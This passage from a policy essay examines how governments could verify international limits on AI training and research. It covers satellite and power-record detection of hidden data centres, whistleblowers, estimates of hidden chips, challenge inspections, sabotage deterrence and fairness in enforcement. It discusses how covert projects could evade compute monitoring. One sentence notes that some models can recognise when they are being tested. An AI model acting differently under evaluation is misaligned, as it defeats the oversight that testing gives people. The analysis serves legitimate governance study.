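|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
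| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9 to 10 months | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Satellites lose their advantage with facilities that are small but still large enough to break a strict limit on training. Infrared images can help show whether a building is in use by detecting its heat, but factories also give off heat.

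The 10 MW boundary is based on one open analysis. Joshua Clymer's software for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish the smallest size that satellites can detect, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods.

Finding a data centre in a country is also harder than recognising one in a picture, because a satellite may photograph an obscure site clearly without anyone thinking to examine the image. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites through news, satellite images and their own earlier work, then estimate each site's capacity from images, permits and company disclosures. They told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some sites are too obscure to appear in news,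 rumours or existing databases. They were most concerned about sites below 100 MW, which is ten times the size that Clymer's software recognised reliably.

The share of the world's capacity with a known location depends heavily on how hard people have looked. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an Epoch figure of 15%, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) similarly estimated that its dataset, drawn from public information, included only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputers. By September 2026, after Epoch AI had expanded its *AI data centers* project, the project covered an estimated 44% of capacity, across 86 sites. A government should not treat the remaining 56% as hidden just because it is unmapped.

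Electricity records can help identify data centres, which tend to draw a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Unlike with satellite images, obtaining them usually requires a utility's cooperation. A steady 10 MW load could also come from a paper mill, a chip factory, a large hospital or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

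*How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW (70% confidence interval) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Even a good screening method would produce many false leads if it had to cover sites as small as 0.1 MW. Suppose one hidden site is among 10,000 ordinary buildings with similar power use, and software flags 90% of hidden sites and 2% of ordinary buildings. It would probably flag the hidden site, but also about 200 ordinary buildings.

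Combining satellite images with electricity records should shorten the list of possible sites. A hospital may use about as much electricity as a data centre, but its ambulances, wards and visitors distinguish it. Sensors near a suspected site could then check for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. They can help confirm what is at a particular site, including one underground, but are of little use for searching a whole country.

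Even a confirmed data centre may be doing permitted work, so inspectors would still need records from inside it to identify a forbidden training run.

Deliberate concealment lowers the chance of detecting a facility of any size. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that observers could not fully rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000. The paper describes the effect of concealment as very uncertain.

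### What people can reveal

People who work on a project can explain its purpose, which satellites cannot observe. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most likely to expose covert projects. This is his informal judgement of the methods' benefits and drawbacks, since nobody has tested them on known covert AI projects.

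A larger project has more people who could report it. If each of 100 employees had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. With ten employees, it would be about 10%. Both chances would be lower if the same fear of punishment kept everyone quiet.

Rewards and protection could raise these chances. Scher takes as a model a US programme that gives people who report violations of securities law 10% to 30% of the money that regulators collect. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A programme for AI might also attract mistaken reports, for example from an employee who has glimpsed a lawful classified project, or malicious ones from people who want to harm a former employer. A report is therefore most useful if it includes something that others can check, such as a building's address or a delivery date.

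Interviews let inspectors ask about gaps in the physical evidence. Inspectors could question engineers separately about what a cluster did in March and compare their answers with its power use. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. But a researcher who knows about a government's secret project may not speak freely in front of that government, so a nervous or incomplete answer is weak evidence.

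Lie detectors are unlikely to solve this problem soon. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would use a weak result only as a reason to investigate further. Better technology could make interviews far more informative. The AI Futures Project's scenario relies partly on improved lie detectors to give governments confidence that no covert project exists by 2040.

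Employment records can help investigators decide whom to ask. Relatively few people can advance the most capable AI systems; Scher estimates tens of thousands overall. If 30 of them left their jobs in the same month and moved to a town with no known AI company, that would be worth investigating. A single researcher who stops publishing gives much less reason to investigate, because AI companies keep most of their work private and researchers also retire, change fields or start companies. Monitoring everyone with the relevant skills would expose many innocent people to suspicion.

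Intelligence agencies can piece together evidence from intercepted messages, financial records and informants. They might learn that a company with no products has rented many AI chips, which could mean a covert project or a start-up preparing its first release. Scher notes that agencies have searched for secret weapons programmes this way, but expects AI research to be harder to find because it needs relatively few chips and no other input with a notable physical footprint.

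AI may also make intelligence harder to interpret. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but flood the available information with noise and disinformation. It concludes that human sources will become more important.

### Why estimates of hidden chips differ

Four estimates often appear in arguments about how large a covert project could be. They measure different things:

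| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Catch a GPU* | Roughly 1 million | Capacity that investigators could not trace to an owner | Modelled sales and ownership, plus judgement |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | Reported cases and market evidence, adjusted for unseen smuggling |
| MIRI's author | 10,000 to 500,000 | Capacity that would escape monitoring under the proposed agreement | Personal guess |
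| AI Futures Project | 1.5% of existing chips | Chips that a joint US–Chinese search would not find | Scenario modelling |

Estimates of the number of hidden chips draw on observations, such as import figures, satellite images and company revenues, that people can misreport or misread. The estimates also depend on assumptions about what nobody has observed.

Epoch's smuggling estimate shows how much these assumptions matter. Epoch thought that reporters and authorities had probably detected between 10% and 80% of diverted capacity, with a median of 25%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It based this range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

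Epoch also estimated the total number of smuggled chips from the number of dealers in China and how many chips each sold. The median was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases, and combining the two estimates gave 660,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates share a few cases, and both methods require a guess about unreported smuggling.

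The 98.5% success rate comes from the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, as reported by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The blog's author helped write the plan, so the post is not an independent assessment. He explains that most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate assumes that the United States and China both care enough about the search succeeding to open these records, although each may also be trying to cheat.

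The same percentage represents more chips as the world's total grows. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% is 300,000, which is within the range MIRI's author guessed. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million by the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that would be 3 million.

It also matters whether the percentage refers to the world's chips or to one country's, because the United States could know where nearly all the world's chips are and still miss about a tenth of China's. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% both to existing chips in general and to China's in particular. But the project's range for what China could divert is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and capacity rented through the cloud. The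 upper end of the project's range would be 280,000 of today's 20 million worldwide, or about a tenth of China's supply.

How much danger a given number of missing chips poses depends on the agreement. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and its plan lets monitored AI development continue in the meantime. MIRI's limit on training is much stricter, and 300,000 H100-equivalents working together could exceed it within hours.

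### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a covert project. It searches for three years and finds nothing. If the project existed, the government would have a 30% chance of detecting it each year, so the chance of missing it in all three years would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If there were no project, the search would certainly find nothing, assuming no false alarms.

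Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.20 × 0.343) / (0.20 × 0.343 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.079

After three quiet years, the chance of a covert project has fallen from 20% to about 8%, but this does not prove that the rival is complying.

The result depends on the detection rate, which the government may have overstated. If the true rate is 10% a year, the probability falls only to about 15%, and if it is 5%, the probability is still nearly 18%. The analysts who dismissed the failed searches in Iraq in effect assumed a detection rate close to zero.

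More years of searching will not necessarily correct a bad estimate of the detection rate. After ten years without finding anything, a government that was sure it had a 30% chance each year of detecting a covert project would put the probability that one exists at 0.7%. If it instead thought that 30% and 5% were equally plausible rates, with the same rate applying every year, it should put that probability at about 7%, ten times higher. This is because, if a project does exist, ten years of failure suggest that the search is poor at detecting it.

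A government could test its detection methods by asking analysts to find data centres whose locations other officials already know. If they found only 12 of 40, a claim to detect nearly everything would look doubtful. The test would still somewhat overstate how well the methods find hidden sites, because nobody is trying to hide a declared data centre.

A search that finds nothing also changes which kind of project is most likely to remain. Suppose the initial 20% consists of a 10% chance of one large facility and a 10% chance of one small one. If a search that would detect 90% of large facilities but only 10% of small ones finds nothing, the chance of a large facility falls to about 1%, while the chance of a small one stays at 10%. Reporting only the combined 11% would hide the fact that any remaining facility is much more likely to be small.

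### Research that needs few chips

An agreement might forbid research that makes AI more capable, as well as large training runs. Violations of a ban on such research could be much harder to detect. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed around half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. At the power levels in the table above, that hardware would draw about 8 kilowatts, far too little to stand out among commercial buildings.

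Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world. A university department could own one for medical research, and even inspectors who visited might not learn which experiments its staff had run the previous year. A cluster of this size would also fall below the monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft agreement.

Eight chips may not be enough to advance the frontier secretly. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need to test them at scale. Some of the most important innovations also bring different benefits at different scales. A covert group might therefore want to use a large, monitored data centre, where inspectors could check the training code for undeclared methods.

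An unfamiliar method would be a reason to ask questions, but its developers might have discovered it before the ban or thought the rules allowed the work. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance, which would make honest mistakes less common and leave violators with fewer excuses. But it is difficult to predict what research will lead to, so those reviewing the plans would also make mistakes.

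Monitors could look for the results of forbidden research by testing new AI models. If a company's model became much more capable without more computation, someone might have improved its algorithms. But researchers cannot yet predict capabilities accurately from the resources used. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and monitors cannot test a model they don't know about.

With so little physical evidence, human sources matter more. Researchers usually keep notes, code and experimental results, which a colleague could report or investigators could find with a warrant. A ban would also discourage many people from attempting this research. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

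Human sources may become less useful if AI systems take over the research. A project would then involve fewer people who could report it, and the AI systems doing the research would be easy to copy. On the other hand, Scher argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But monitors can watch only the systems they know about, so he considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

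## From suspicion to action: rules for inspections, presumptions and sanctions

Suppose a government has searched as well as it can and thinks another state may be running 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents at a site there. It could ask about the site, demand to see it, impose sanctions or bomb it. An agreement can settle in advance which of these steps its members may take, and on how much evidence. The draft agreement on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 contains detailed rules of this kind. No government has adopted the draft, so its rules are untested.

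### One suspicion under the draft agreement

If both states have joined the agreement, the worried government first sends a message about its concern to the suspected state, with copies to the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and to the head of the Technical Body, which coordinates inspections. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify. It might explain that the site is an aluminium smelter, or admit that a ministry forgot to declare the site.

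If the answer is unconvincing, the worried government can request a challenge inspection. The request requires credible information about dangerous AI activities, and every member of the Executive Council must agree to it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. During that time, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The host and the government that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors.

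The inspectors would have a fairly simple task, because members have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Finding 10,000 undeclared chips would establish a breach, whatever they had been used for. Scher and colleagues point out that a large data centre is immediately recognisable to anyone inside it. If the site really were a smelter, a visit could clear it, much as one cleared the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. A visit could not clear a declared data centre so easily, because the chips are supposed to be there, so the draft relies on continuous monitoring for those sites.

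A host that used all the time allowed could keep inspectors out for six days, plus however long the Council took to decide. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days. The earlier estimate of three days assumed the chips would work more slowly. At either speed, a forbidden training run might be over before inspectors arrived. The host would have trouble removing that much hardware unnoticed, but it could delete files. Members may request an inspection without first asking for clarification. This gives a violator less warning, but it may turn a clerical error into an international accusation.

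Each member must accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit. That is many more than the three or seven visits that the Soviet Union and the United States argued about in 1963, but too few for a broad search. If software flagged 200 ordinary buildings in one member's territory as possible data centres, inspecting them all would take ten years. Members would need other evidence to shorten the list first.

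If the Council decides that the state has violated the agreement, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

### What the draft presumes

An inspector who found a forbidden training run could rarely prove that the developer was trying to build superintelligence. Article II of the draft removes the need for that proof by requiring the other members to assume this aim if a developer exceeds the agreement's training limits without authorisation.

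The presumption applies only to the developer's purpose. Someone still has to show that the training run took place, and the presumption does not let anyone infer this from secrecy or a refused visit.

The rule could still produce a false alarm. Suppose a company has permission to train a weather model with 9 × 10²³ operations and, because of an engineering mistake, uses 15% more. The total is just over 10²⁴, which exceeds the limit, and the article gives the company no way to rebut the presumption by showing that it was building a weather model. The Technical Body can authorise larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but that helps only developers who know in advance that they need an exception.

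The presumption may also cover much smaller runs. The article that sets the limits requires members to report any run above 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week. If failing to report such a run counts as a violation of the limits, a small laboratory that forgot to report one would face the same presumption as a secret state project. A better rule would let the developer rebut the presumption with training code and records.

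The draft also requires owners to switch off chips if the Technical Body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Inspectors or approved devices then keep checking that the chips stay off. Similarly, the Technical Body can refuse permission for a training run if the developer does not provide enough access to its data. As with the American rule on drug factories that refuse inspection, these measures do not require anyone to guess what the owner or developer is hiding.

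An honest owner can lose a lot of money under this rule. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which makes 10,000 of them worth roughly $310 million. If the chips stay useful for four years, each idle month costs the owner about $6.5 million. But the owner gets the chips back once monitoring improves, so the mistake is much easier to reverse than a mistaken air strike.

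### Whether a refusal could justify force

A member that refuses a challenge inspection breaches the agreement, and the Council could then call for sanctions without showing that any training had taken place. However, no article treats a refusal as proof of forbidden training.

The rules on force are less clear. Article XII lets a member take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of certain articles. The draft does not define credible evidence. The articles it lists cover training, chip declarations, chip production, monitoring and research. They do not include Article X, which requires members to admit challenge inspectors.

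A government that wanted to attack could try to get around this omission by citing Article I, which is on the list and obliges members to carry out all the agreement's verification arrangements, including challenge inspections. But Article XII also requires evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence, and refusing an inspection is not such an activity.

The rules on leaving the agreement support this narrower reading. A state that has withdrawn remains subject to Protective Actions only if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards superintelligence. If even withdrawal does not justify Protective Actions on its own, a refused visit should not either.

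A government would probably combine a refusal with other evidence. Suppose import records show that 10,000 chips are missing, satellites show new cooling towers at the northern site, and the state has turned inspectors away. The chips and towers suggest a data centre, and the refusal makes an innocent explanation somewhat less likely. Many officials would call the combination credible evidence. With only the refusal and the state's bad record, they would be in much the same position as the analysts who misjudged Iraq.

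Refusing continuous monitoring at a declared data centre would be more suspicious. Article VII, which is on the list, requires states to accept this monitoring, and a state that cannot tolerate it can switch off the chips instead. A state that refuses monitoring but keeps the chips running has rejected an option that would reveal very little about its work.

Scher and colleagues could remove much of the uncertainty by defining what evidence each response requires. For example, secrecy, refusals and past violations could justify questions and inspections, while Protective Actions would require direct evidence of undeclared chips, forbidden training or forbidden research. The agreement would then not permit an attack on a violator that hid all direct evidence, which supporters of the draft might consider too dangerous. But they would have to explain how a compliant state could avoid being attacked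 by mistake under a looser rule.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article IX of the Convention gives each member the right to demand an inspection of any place under another member's control. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

The draft AI agreement and the chemical treaty differ most in how they handle disagreement over an inspection. The draft AI agreement requires every Council member to approve it. Under the chemical treaty, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

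The host can still protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may propose alternatives to full access, but it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. Examples of managed access in the treaty's inspection annex include covering sensitive equipment, logging off computers and testing samples only for the presence or absence of banned chemicals.

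Some of these measures would work badly for AI. Logging off the computers in a chemical plant protects business secrets and still lets inspectors examine the pipes and tanks. In a data centre, it could remove most of the evidence the inspectors came to see.

After the visit, the inspectors report what they found and how much access and cooperation they received. If the host rejects an observer from the accusing state, they report that too. Governments can therefore see that a host obstructed the inspection without having to treat the obstruction as a finding about chemical weapons.

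The *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), from the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection from the time the treaty took effect in 1997 up to July 2025. Members did have suspicions during that time. They asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions, in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it without requesting an inspection there.

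One likely reason for the lack of requests is that a challenge inspection is a public accusation. The accuser has to provide the information behind its concern, which could expose intelligence sources, and it may look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Other missions can be less confrontational, particularly when the host has asked for help. Without requests, there is also no record of how often compliant members would refuse a challenge inspection.

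Members have used the milder procedure for requesting clarification. France submitted a joint request on 5 March 2026 and a further note about it 60 days later, on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The treaty allows a member whose doubts are unresolved after 60 days to ask for a special session of all members, but the dates do not show whether France planned to do so.

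Some lawyers think states have failed to request challenge inspections when they were most needed. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. It also questions their decision to bomb a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had observed nothing inconsistent with the ban the previous November. Another inspection could have tested the suspicions about the sites, but the three governments also wanted to punish Syria for the attack and deter the next one, which an inspection would not have done.

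Inspections at short notice also require a lot of routine preparation. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter their territory, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Under an AI agreement with a 24-hour deadline, a compliant host could easily appear to be stalling because it was slow to issue visas.

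### Sabotage without an agreement

States can act on a suspicion without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM, in which rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The sabotage could range from covert interference that spoils a training run to a physical attack on a data centre.

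Under MAIM, each state gathers its own intelligence, decides whether a rival's project is too dangerous and chooses how to respond. This could be much faster than waiting for the Executive Council, and no rival could veto the response. But the accused state has no right to five days to explain itself, and nobody outside the accusing government has to check the evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. But a nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack, which is usually hard to mistake for something else, while a state under MAIM threatens to respond to a project whose purpose it has to infer. In AI Frontiers' example, a stockpile of chips for a cloud service could therefore provoke an attack.

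Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty hardware or bad code. A government that expects covert sabotage might blame a rival for such a failure and retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that MAIM could become unstable without care. They propose that states tell each other clearly which actions would lead to which responses, build AI infrastructure far from cities and make their data centres more transparent. They add that setting thresholds for escalation and monitoring rivals' projects need continual attention and have no purely technical solution. Their proposals would probably reduce misperception, but transparency requires much of what an agreement requires. A state that opens its data centres to reassure rivals has to decide who may enter, what they may see and what happens if they are refused.

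Agreements and sabotage can also be combined. Scher and colleagues designed their draft partly to make sabotage a credible threat, since chips are easier to disable when they are concentrated in declared sites. Article XII lets a single member act first and face the Council's review afterwards. Unlike a state acting under MAIM, the member must use force only as a last resort, keep it proportionate and publicly state what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against actions that meet these conditions, but a state attacked by mistake would probably dispute that the attack met them.

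### Rules that reduce mistakes

An inspection harms a compliant state much less than sanctions do, so it can be justified at a much lower probability of cheating. If members request one whenever they think there is a 10% chance of a violation, and their estimates are accurate, about nine in ten of the states they inspect will be compliant. This is the expected result of using weak signals properly, to decide where to look, though critics might call it a 90% failure rate.

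This makes abuse of inspection requests harder to punish. After a challenge inspection, the Executive Council under the Chemical Weapons Convention reviews whether the accuser abused its rights and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs. Reviewers should ask what the accuser knew and whether it presented the evidence honestly. If they punished every request that led to an inspection finding nothing, governments would keep their suspicions to themselves until they were ready to act on them. The draft AI agreement contains no specific penalty for frivolous requests, although the need for the Council's approval should stop many of them.

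The draft lets the Council review Protective Actions and sanction the attacker if it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. But the Council normally decides by consensus. If this applies to these findings, a Council member that had attacked the wrong site could block the finding against itself. The chemical treaty's rule that neither side may vote on stopping an inspection would be a good model.

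Reviewers would also need to know what evidence the attacker had. The draft requires the attacker to publish the purpose of its action and identify the assets it targeted, but not to disclose its evidence. It would be better if the attacker deposited its evidence, and its estimate of the probability of a violation, with a neutral body before acting, so that it could not later strengthen its case with evidence it found after the attack.

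Scher and colleagues want members to try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, before using force. However, members may skip these in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Because a large cluster could complete a forbidden run within days, a worried government could treat almost any suspected project as time-sensitive. The exception would be safer if it required evidence that a dangerous run was under way and that switching off the chips or cutting their power could not stop it in time.

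The best sequence of steps also depends on how easily each one can be undone if it turns out to be a mistake. A temporary order to switch off chips should come before sanctions, because the owner can switch the chips back on the next day, while sanctions may take years to lift. Nobody can undo deaths from an air strike.

### Inspections by lottery

A state may refuse a challenge inspection because accepting it looks like admitting that the suspicion is reasonable. Random inspections avoid this problem. If a lottery picks 30 of 300 declared data centres each year, the owners of those 30 have no reason to feel accused, and an owner who refuses cannot complain that a rival singled it out. The OPCW already uses a weighted lottery to select some ordinary chemical plants for routine inspection.

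In this example, each site has a 10% chance of selection in a year and a 27% chance of at least one visit in three years. Those odds could deter a firm that expected inspectors to recognise a violation and impose a heavy penalty, but they would do little to deter a government that thought it could gain a decisive military advantage within a few months.

Random inspections would also provide an estimate of the base rate of violations, which almost everyone studying covert AI development lacks. If inspectors visited 60 sites chosen at random and found no violations, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such sites were in violation. If the rate were 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This assumes inspectors would notice any violation at a site they visited.

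Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could also check samples of chip sales records instead of reading them all. If 1% of the records were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false record about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would be about 26%. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing widespread falsification but could easily miss a single shipment to a secret project.

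Random inspections of declared data centres cannot reveal undeclared ones, because only declared sites can be selected. Inspectors could hold a second lottery among buildings with suitable power supplies. They would mostly find hospitals and factories, but the owners would know that every building with a similar power supply had the same chance of being selected.

### Inspections that protect secrets

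A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating if inspectors can check compliance without learning anything else, because compliant states then have fewer reasons to refuse. With the earlier refusal rates of 40% for compliant states and 80% for violators, a refusal raised the chance of cheating from 5% to only 9.5%. Suppose 30% of compliant states refuse because of secret work at the site and another 10% refuse on principle.

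Suppose inspectors adopt a method that shows only whether a forbidden training run took place. If every state with secret work accepts it, only 10% of compliant states still refuse, so the ratio rises to 8 and a refusal implies a 30% chance of cheating.

But states with secrets may not trust the new method. If half of them still fear it would leak information, 25% of compliant states will refuse. The ratio is then 3.2 and the probability only 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an observer should not treat a refusal as damning just because engineers believe their method protects secrets. The hosts have to believe it too, and they probably won't unless their own experts can examine the equipment. The inspectors also need to know that those experts have not tampered with it.

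Inspectors could check a data centre by rerunning some of the jobs its owner has declared. The owner keeps a record of each job. Inspectors pick a few at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them inside the building. The inspectors learn only whether the results match the records. They would also have to check that the declared jobs account for all the computation the chips performed, since an owner could report every permitted job accurately and leave out a forbidden one.

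Another method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. With 2025 algorithms, training a large model requires much faster connections than running one. A data centre with slow connections could therefore serve customers but would struggle to train a large model. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the customers' data. New training methods might need less communication, which is one reason the draft agreement restricts research into them.

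The table compares the main tools that Scher and colleagues discuss.

| Tool | What it could establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Which chips are at a site and whether they are switched off | Nuclear inspectors use all three now |
| Satellite images and power records | Whether a large undeclared data centre may exist | Available, but weak for small sites |
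| Slow connections between chips | That large-scale training would be impractical | Possible with current hardware, but dependent on training methods |
| Location tracking through chip software | Where chips are | Possible on some current chips, but not secure against a determined state |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether an owner described its computation accurately | Research; no international agreement uses it |
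| Tamper-resistant controls built into chips | What distant chips are doing, without a visit | Research; probably years from secure use |

In their draft, Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop. Writing in November 2025, they knew of no significant progress and still thought two to five more years was the most relevant estimate. Manufacturers would then have to produce new chips, or engineers would have to modify old ones. They think this might take another one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

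Until such controls are ready, Scher and colleagues expect verification to require either continuous on-site monitoring or chips that stay switched off. Neither is attractive to a government that also uses the data centre for intelligence work. It might turn inspectors away to protect that work, even if it had never trained a forbidden model.

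## Who bears the mistakes: unequal treatment of states, firms and researchers

Governments that refuse inspections to protect intelligence work look more suspicious than governments with nothing to protect. Acting on refusals therefore does the most harm to parties with lawful reasons to refuse, who may share a nationality or a type of government.

An overseer can have good reasons to treat two parties differently. If customs records show 10,000 unexplained AI chips arriving in one country and none in its neighbour, it makes sense to ask the first country more questions.

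A rule can also harm some parties more than others even when it applies equally to all. If every ministry has five days to answer questions, one with two AI specialists is much more likely to miss the deadline than one with 200.

A risk assessment is prejudiced when it uses a party's identity in place of evidence. For example, an official might treat a closed data centre as a warning sign in a rival country but as a sensible precaution in an allied one. One test is to swap the countries' names in the file. If the assessment changes, the official should be able to justify the change with a fact about the two countries, such as a difference in how often their compliant companies refuse inspections.

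### One rule and two error rates

Even a real difference of this kind creates a dilemma. In an invented example, an agreement covers 200 AI companies, 100 in each of two countries, and five companies in each country violate it. Violators refuse inspectors with probability 0.8 in both countries. In the guarded country, security laws make managers wary of foreign visitors, so compliant companies refuse with probability 0.6. In the open country, compliant companies refuse with probability 0.1.

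Inspectors who approach every company in the guarded country can expect 61 refusals, 57 from compliant companies and 4 from violators, so a company that refuses has about a 7% chance of being a violator. In the open country, they can expect 9 or 10 refusals from compliant companies and 4 from violators, which raises that chance to about 30%.

A regulator that ignored nationality would estimate about an 11% chance of covert development at every company that refused inspection. If it considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, it would act on any probability above 10%, so it would act against all of them. Compliant companies would then have a 60% chance of being falsely accused in the guarded country and a 10% chance in the open one.

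If the regulator instead used the separate estimates of 7% and 30%, it would act only on refusals in the open country.

| Policy | False alarms, guarded country | False alarms, open country | Violators missed, guarded country | Violators missed, open country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every refusal | 57 | 9.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Act on refusals in the open country only | 0 | 9.5 | 5 | 1 |

Correcting for nationality does less harm overall than acting on every refusal. If each miss counts as nine false alarms, the harm equals 63.5 false alarms with the correction and 84.5 without it. But if two companies sent identical letters of refusal, only the one in the open country would face action. Every violator in the guarded country would escape. Other governments would also have a reason to pass secrecy laws, since these would make their companies' refusals look normal.

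Companies refuse inspections because of the security law, and nationality is only a crude proxy for whether that law applies to them. The regulator could check whether it applies to a particular company, or offer a form of inspection that the law allows. If this reduced refusals by compliant companies in the guarded country to 10%, a refusal would be equally strong evidence in both countries, and one rule would produce equal errors.

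### What the impossibility results rule out

Researchers studied a similar conflict after a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

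Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, using an equation that links four quantities. In the terms of AI inspections, the precision of a warning sign is the share of flagged parties that really are violators. The equation is:

false-alarm rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If a warning sign is equally precise in two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot have both the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate, unless the sign never produces a false alarm. In the Florida data that Chouldechova examined, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a rating that was equally precise for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

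Suppose the open country had 20 violators instead of five, and the regulator used a sign with a precision of 30% and a miss rate of 20% in both countries. The regulator would falsely flag about 10% of compliant companies in the guarded country and 47% in the open one. The rate would be almost five times as high in the open country because more companies there were cheating.

A related theorem covers methods that give each party a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions, which in this setting would be:

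- Among the parties in each group that receive a given probability, that share really are violators.
- Compliant parties receive the same average probability in both groups.
- Violators receive the same average probability in both groups.

One theorem shows that a method can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A second shows that it can come close only if the situation is close to one of those two cases.

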